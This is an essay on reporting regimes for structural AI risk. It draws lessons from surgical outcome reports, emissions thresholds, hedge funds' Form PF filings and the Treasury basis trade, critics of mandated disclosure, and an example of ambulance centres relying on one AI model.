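Those studies looked only at people who had the operation. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Using data on about 1.8 million cases, they compared the trend in the two states with the trend elsewhere. The reports had led surgeons to operate on more of the healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3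 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. In an earlier survey they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the reports.

If a law required publishing how many patients came to harm with each AI product, application providers might similarly refuse to sell to the hospitals with the sickest patients. Confidential reports would give them less reason to refuse.

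Reporting thresholds create another way to game the figures. American power plants have to report greenhouse gases if they emit more than 25,000 tons a year, and some companies own plants both above and below that threshold. According to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*, these companies cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them by 25 to 60 per cent at the plants that did not. An AI host could likewise move customers to a subsidiary below the threshold, so the threshold should apply to the whole corporate group.

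### What hedge funds' reports showed regulators

The closest precedent for monitoring structural risk is Form PF, which managers of US hedge funds and other private funds file confidentially. Congress required this reporting in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the first managers filed in 2012. The form is meant to help a council of US financial regulators see risks to the whole financial system, though it also supports investor protection.

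Regulators have used it to track a strategy called the basis trade. A fund buys a US government bond (a Treasury) and sells a futures contract, which is a promise to deliver such a bond later at a slightly higher price. The profit on each bond is tiny, so funds borrow heavily to buy many of them. *Basis trades*, an article on the website Risk.net, cites a Bank of England official who said leverage of 40 to 60 times was common in March 2020. A fund with leverage of 50 loses all its own money if its position falls in value by 2 per cent. If many such funds have to sell at once, they can disrupt the market through which the US government borrows.

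That seemed to happen in March 2020, when investors rushed for cash at the start of the pandemic and the Treasury market was severely strained. Market commentators partly blamed hedge funds. *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings* (Banegas, Monin and Petrasek, 2021) used Form PF to estimate that large hedge funds sold $173 billion of Treasuries that month, about 16 per cent of their holdings. Most of the sales came from funds that were probably doing the basis trade. The reports therefore confirmed that hedge funds had sold heavily, but they also corrected the commentators' account, because hedge funds' sales were not unusually large compared with those of foreign investors and mutual funds, which also sold heavily that quarter.

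In *The Cross-Border Trail of the Treasury Basis Trade*, Barth, Beltran and colleagues (2025) combined the form with other data and found that official statistics missed about $1.4 trillion of Treasuries held by hedge funds in the Cayman Islands at the end of 2024. The funds had pledged many of these bonds as security for loans, so the institutions that normally report such holdings probably no longer saw them.

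The mistake spread because US statisticians assume that any Treasuries they cannot trace to another group belong to households. As a result, Americans appeared to save about 8 per cent of their income in 2023 and 2024, when the true figure was probably nearer 6 per cent. AI statistics could go wrong in the same way if an agency assigned all untraced use to one group, such as small businesses.

The form also helps regulators choose whom to inspect. The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* describes how staff look for managers whose reported returns or risks do not fit their funds' strategies. Some of these reviews have led to inspections and enforcement investigations.

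#### What regulators still missed

Regulators cannot see the basis trade directly, because funds report totals instead of individual trades. Monin (2026), in *Decomposing Hedge Funds’ U.S. Treasury Exposures*, therefore estimates each likely fund's basis trade as the smallest of three amounts:

basis trade = min(Treasuries held, Treasury futures sold, net borrowing against bonds)

A fund that held $10 billion of Treasuries, had sold $8 billion of futures and had borrowed $9 billion would count as having an $8 billion basis trade. If it had sold $3 billion of those futures for some other purpose, its true basis trade would be $5 billion. The estimate for all large funds was about $830 billion in September 2025. One extra question on the form could have replaced much of this guesswork. An AI authority should therefore try to calculate its main measures from trial data before it finalizes its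 form.

Some firms did not have to file Form PF at all, because only registered investment advisers file it. Archegos was exempt from registering because it was a family office, managing the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang. It used about $20 billion of its own money, plus loans from several banks, to build a portfolio of about $100 billion. The firm collapsed in March 2021 and cost the banks roughly $9.5 billion. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform urged the SEC to find out whether the exemption was creating blind spots (*Letter to SEC Needed Hedge Fund Reforms in the wake of Archegos*, 2021).

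The information also arrived slowly. The study of the March 2020 sales appeared 19 months later. Managers filed only periodic reports until 2023, when the SEC adopted a rule requiring large hedge fund managers to report signs of serious stress within 72 hours, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Boosts Private Fund Reporting Requirements* (2023).

After more than a decade of filings, the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, still found "significant information gaps", according to their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2024). One of their remedies was to make all quarterly filers use calendar quarters, because some had been using quarters based on their own financial years. Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) explains that the regulators have postponed the new requirements to July 2027 while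 they consider removing some of them.

The regulators may also exempt more managers from filing the form. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion in private funds. In *“PF” Stands for Please Fix* (2026), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce supports the change, arguing that the form produces a lot of data at great expense without giving a useful view of private funds.

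Monin's figures partly support her. The 50 funds with the largest positions account for about 90 per cent of large hedge funds' exposure to Treasuries, so reports from small funds add little information about this market. But her broader criticism goes too far, since Monin could not have calculated that share without the form.

Reporting did not stop the risk from growing. By September 2025 the basis trade was about twice as large as at its peak before the 2020 sell-off. In December 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that will require more Treasury trades to go through clearing houses, which collect deposits against losses, but the rule has not yet taken full effect. Regulators may have been right to tolerate the trade, because it also helps keep bond and futures prices in line. Still, a legislature that wants to limit dependence on AI models cannot expect reports alone to do it.

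### Critics who want more than disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on it. Patients sign consent forms and borrowers sign loan documents that they have not read or do not understand. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for attention. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and looks like action, even when a direct rule would work better.

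This is a strong argument against a law that would, for example, make hospitals hand every patient a leaflet about the AI model that reads their scans. The boilerplate in companies' annual reports also supports the argument. It is weaker against reports to a statistical agency, which employs people to read them. But the political warning still applies, because a legislature could pass a reporting law and then treat the problem as solved.

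Mary Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, is more hopeful but expects success to take years or decades. Her main example is American financial reporting. The laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise companies' reports, and they left out railways and banks. Reporting improved because investors and accountants came to rely on it and because Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises.

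Some campaigners do not want to wait that long. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders. They warned that voluntary openness by companies would not be enough without "binding federal standards". They want the government to set safety standards for advanced AI and require independent audits, because they do not trust companies to write their own rules.

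The letter supports both disclosure and standards. It is about dangerous models and does not mention market concentration or dependence. A comparable rule for structural risk might forbid any one model from serving more than half of a country's ambulance centres.

The usual reply is that rules need evidence first, which was also the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Nobody knows whether sharing a model becomes dangerous when 30 per cent of ambulance centres use it or when 70 per cent do. A badly chosen limit could force some centres to use a worse model. Reports would supply the missing evidence, which regulators could then use to write the rules.

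AI may be changing too fast for this sequence. *Unmitigated?* cites US census figures showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August. It also cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The study of hedge funds' March 2020 sales took 19 months to publish, and at that rate of doubling, the tasks agents can complete would become more than six times as long in that time. Legislators who waited for a similar study before drafting a rule would be relying on a description of much weaker AI.

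The reply is therefore right about some rules but not others. Making ambulance centres rehearse an outage is cheap and useful however many of them rely on the same model, so a legislature can require it immediately. For more expensive measures, the law can set in advance which reported findings would trigger them. For example, it could say that if more than half the centres rely on one model and cannot cope without it, all new contracts must include a second model. The legislature might set the threshold at the wrong level, so it should let the regulator adjust it as evidence comes in.

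### When nobody is at fault

Every ambulance centre using model 1 may have bought the best product available. The application providers may have chosen the best model, and its developer may have won customers by making it good. An investigator would find nobody to punish, yet the centres would still be exposed to the same failure.

Financial regulators face a similar problem. *Basis trades* treats the strategy as a risky activity rather than the fault of particular funds. It argues that regulators also have to look at the banks that lend to the funds and the deposits that clearing houses require, so several agencies have to work together. Similarly, an AI regulator with power only over developers could not make ambulance centres hire more staff.

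In a market investigation, Britain's competition authority can order changes because a market works badly, even if no firm has broken the law. In 2009 it ordered the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports. BAA owned so many airports largely because the government had privatised them as a single company. The process is slow, however. BAA challenged the decision in court and did not sell Stansted until 2013.

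### Concentration without harm

A high market share does not prove that anyone is worse off. Monin concludes only that the size, concentration and borrowing of hedge funds create "the potential for systemic stress". In April 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs, funds closed about $60 billion of positions in another heavily leveraged Treasury trade, which probably worsened the strain in the market. By September their positions were back to the earlier level. Officials could read these figures as a warning or as evidence that the market can absorb a shock.

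The ambulance example has the same ambiguity. If model 1 fails at the busiest hour, each of its 42 centres falls behind by 10 calls, or 420 altogether. The other 38 centres still have working software, so their five handlers can each take 15 calls an hour, or 75 per centre. That is 15 more than a centre normally receives, so together they have room for 570 extra calls. If the phone system can redirect calls, nobody has to wait. With redirection, callers would have to wait only if more than 48 centres, or 60 per cent, used the same model. With one more handler on duty at each centre, nobody would have to wait even if all 80 used it.

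Reducing concentration can also do harm. Suppose model 1 wrongly ranks 2 per cent of urgent calls and the next-best model wrongly ranks 4 per cent. Moving 50,000 urgent calls a year to the second model would add about 1,000 mistakes. The regulator would have to weigh those mistakes against the damage from a rare outage. It could estimate that damage by switching off the software in a rehearsal with simulated calls.
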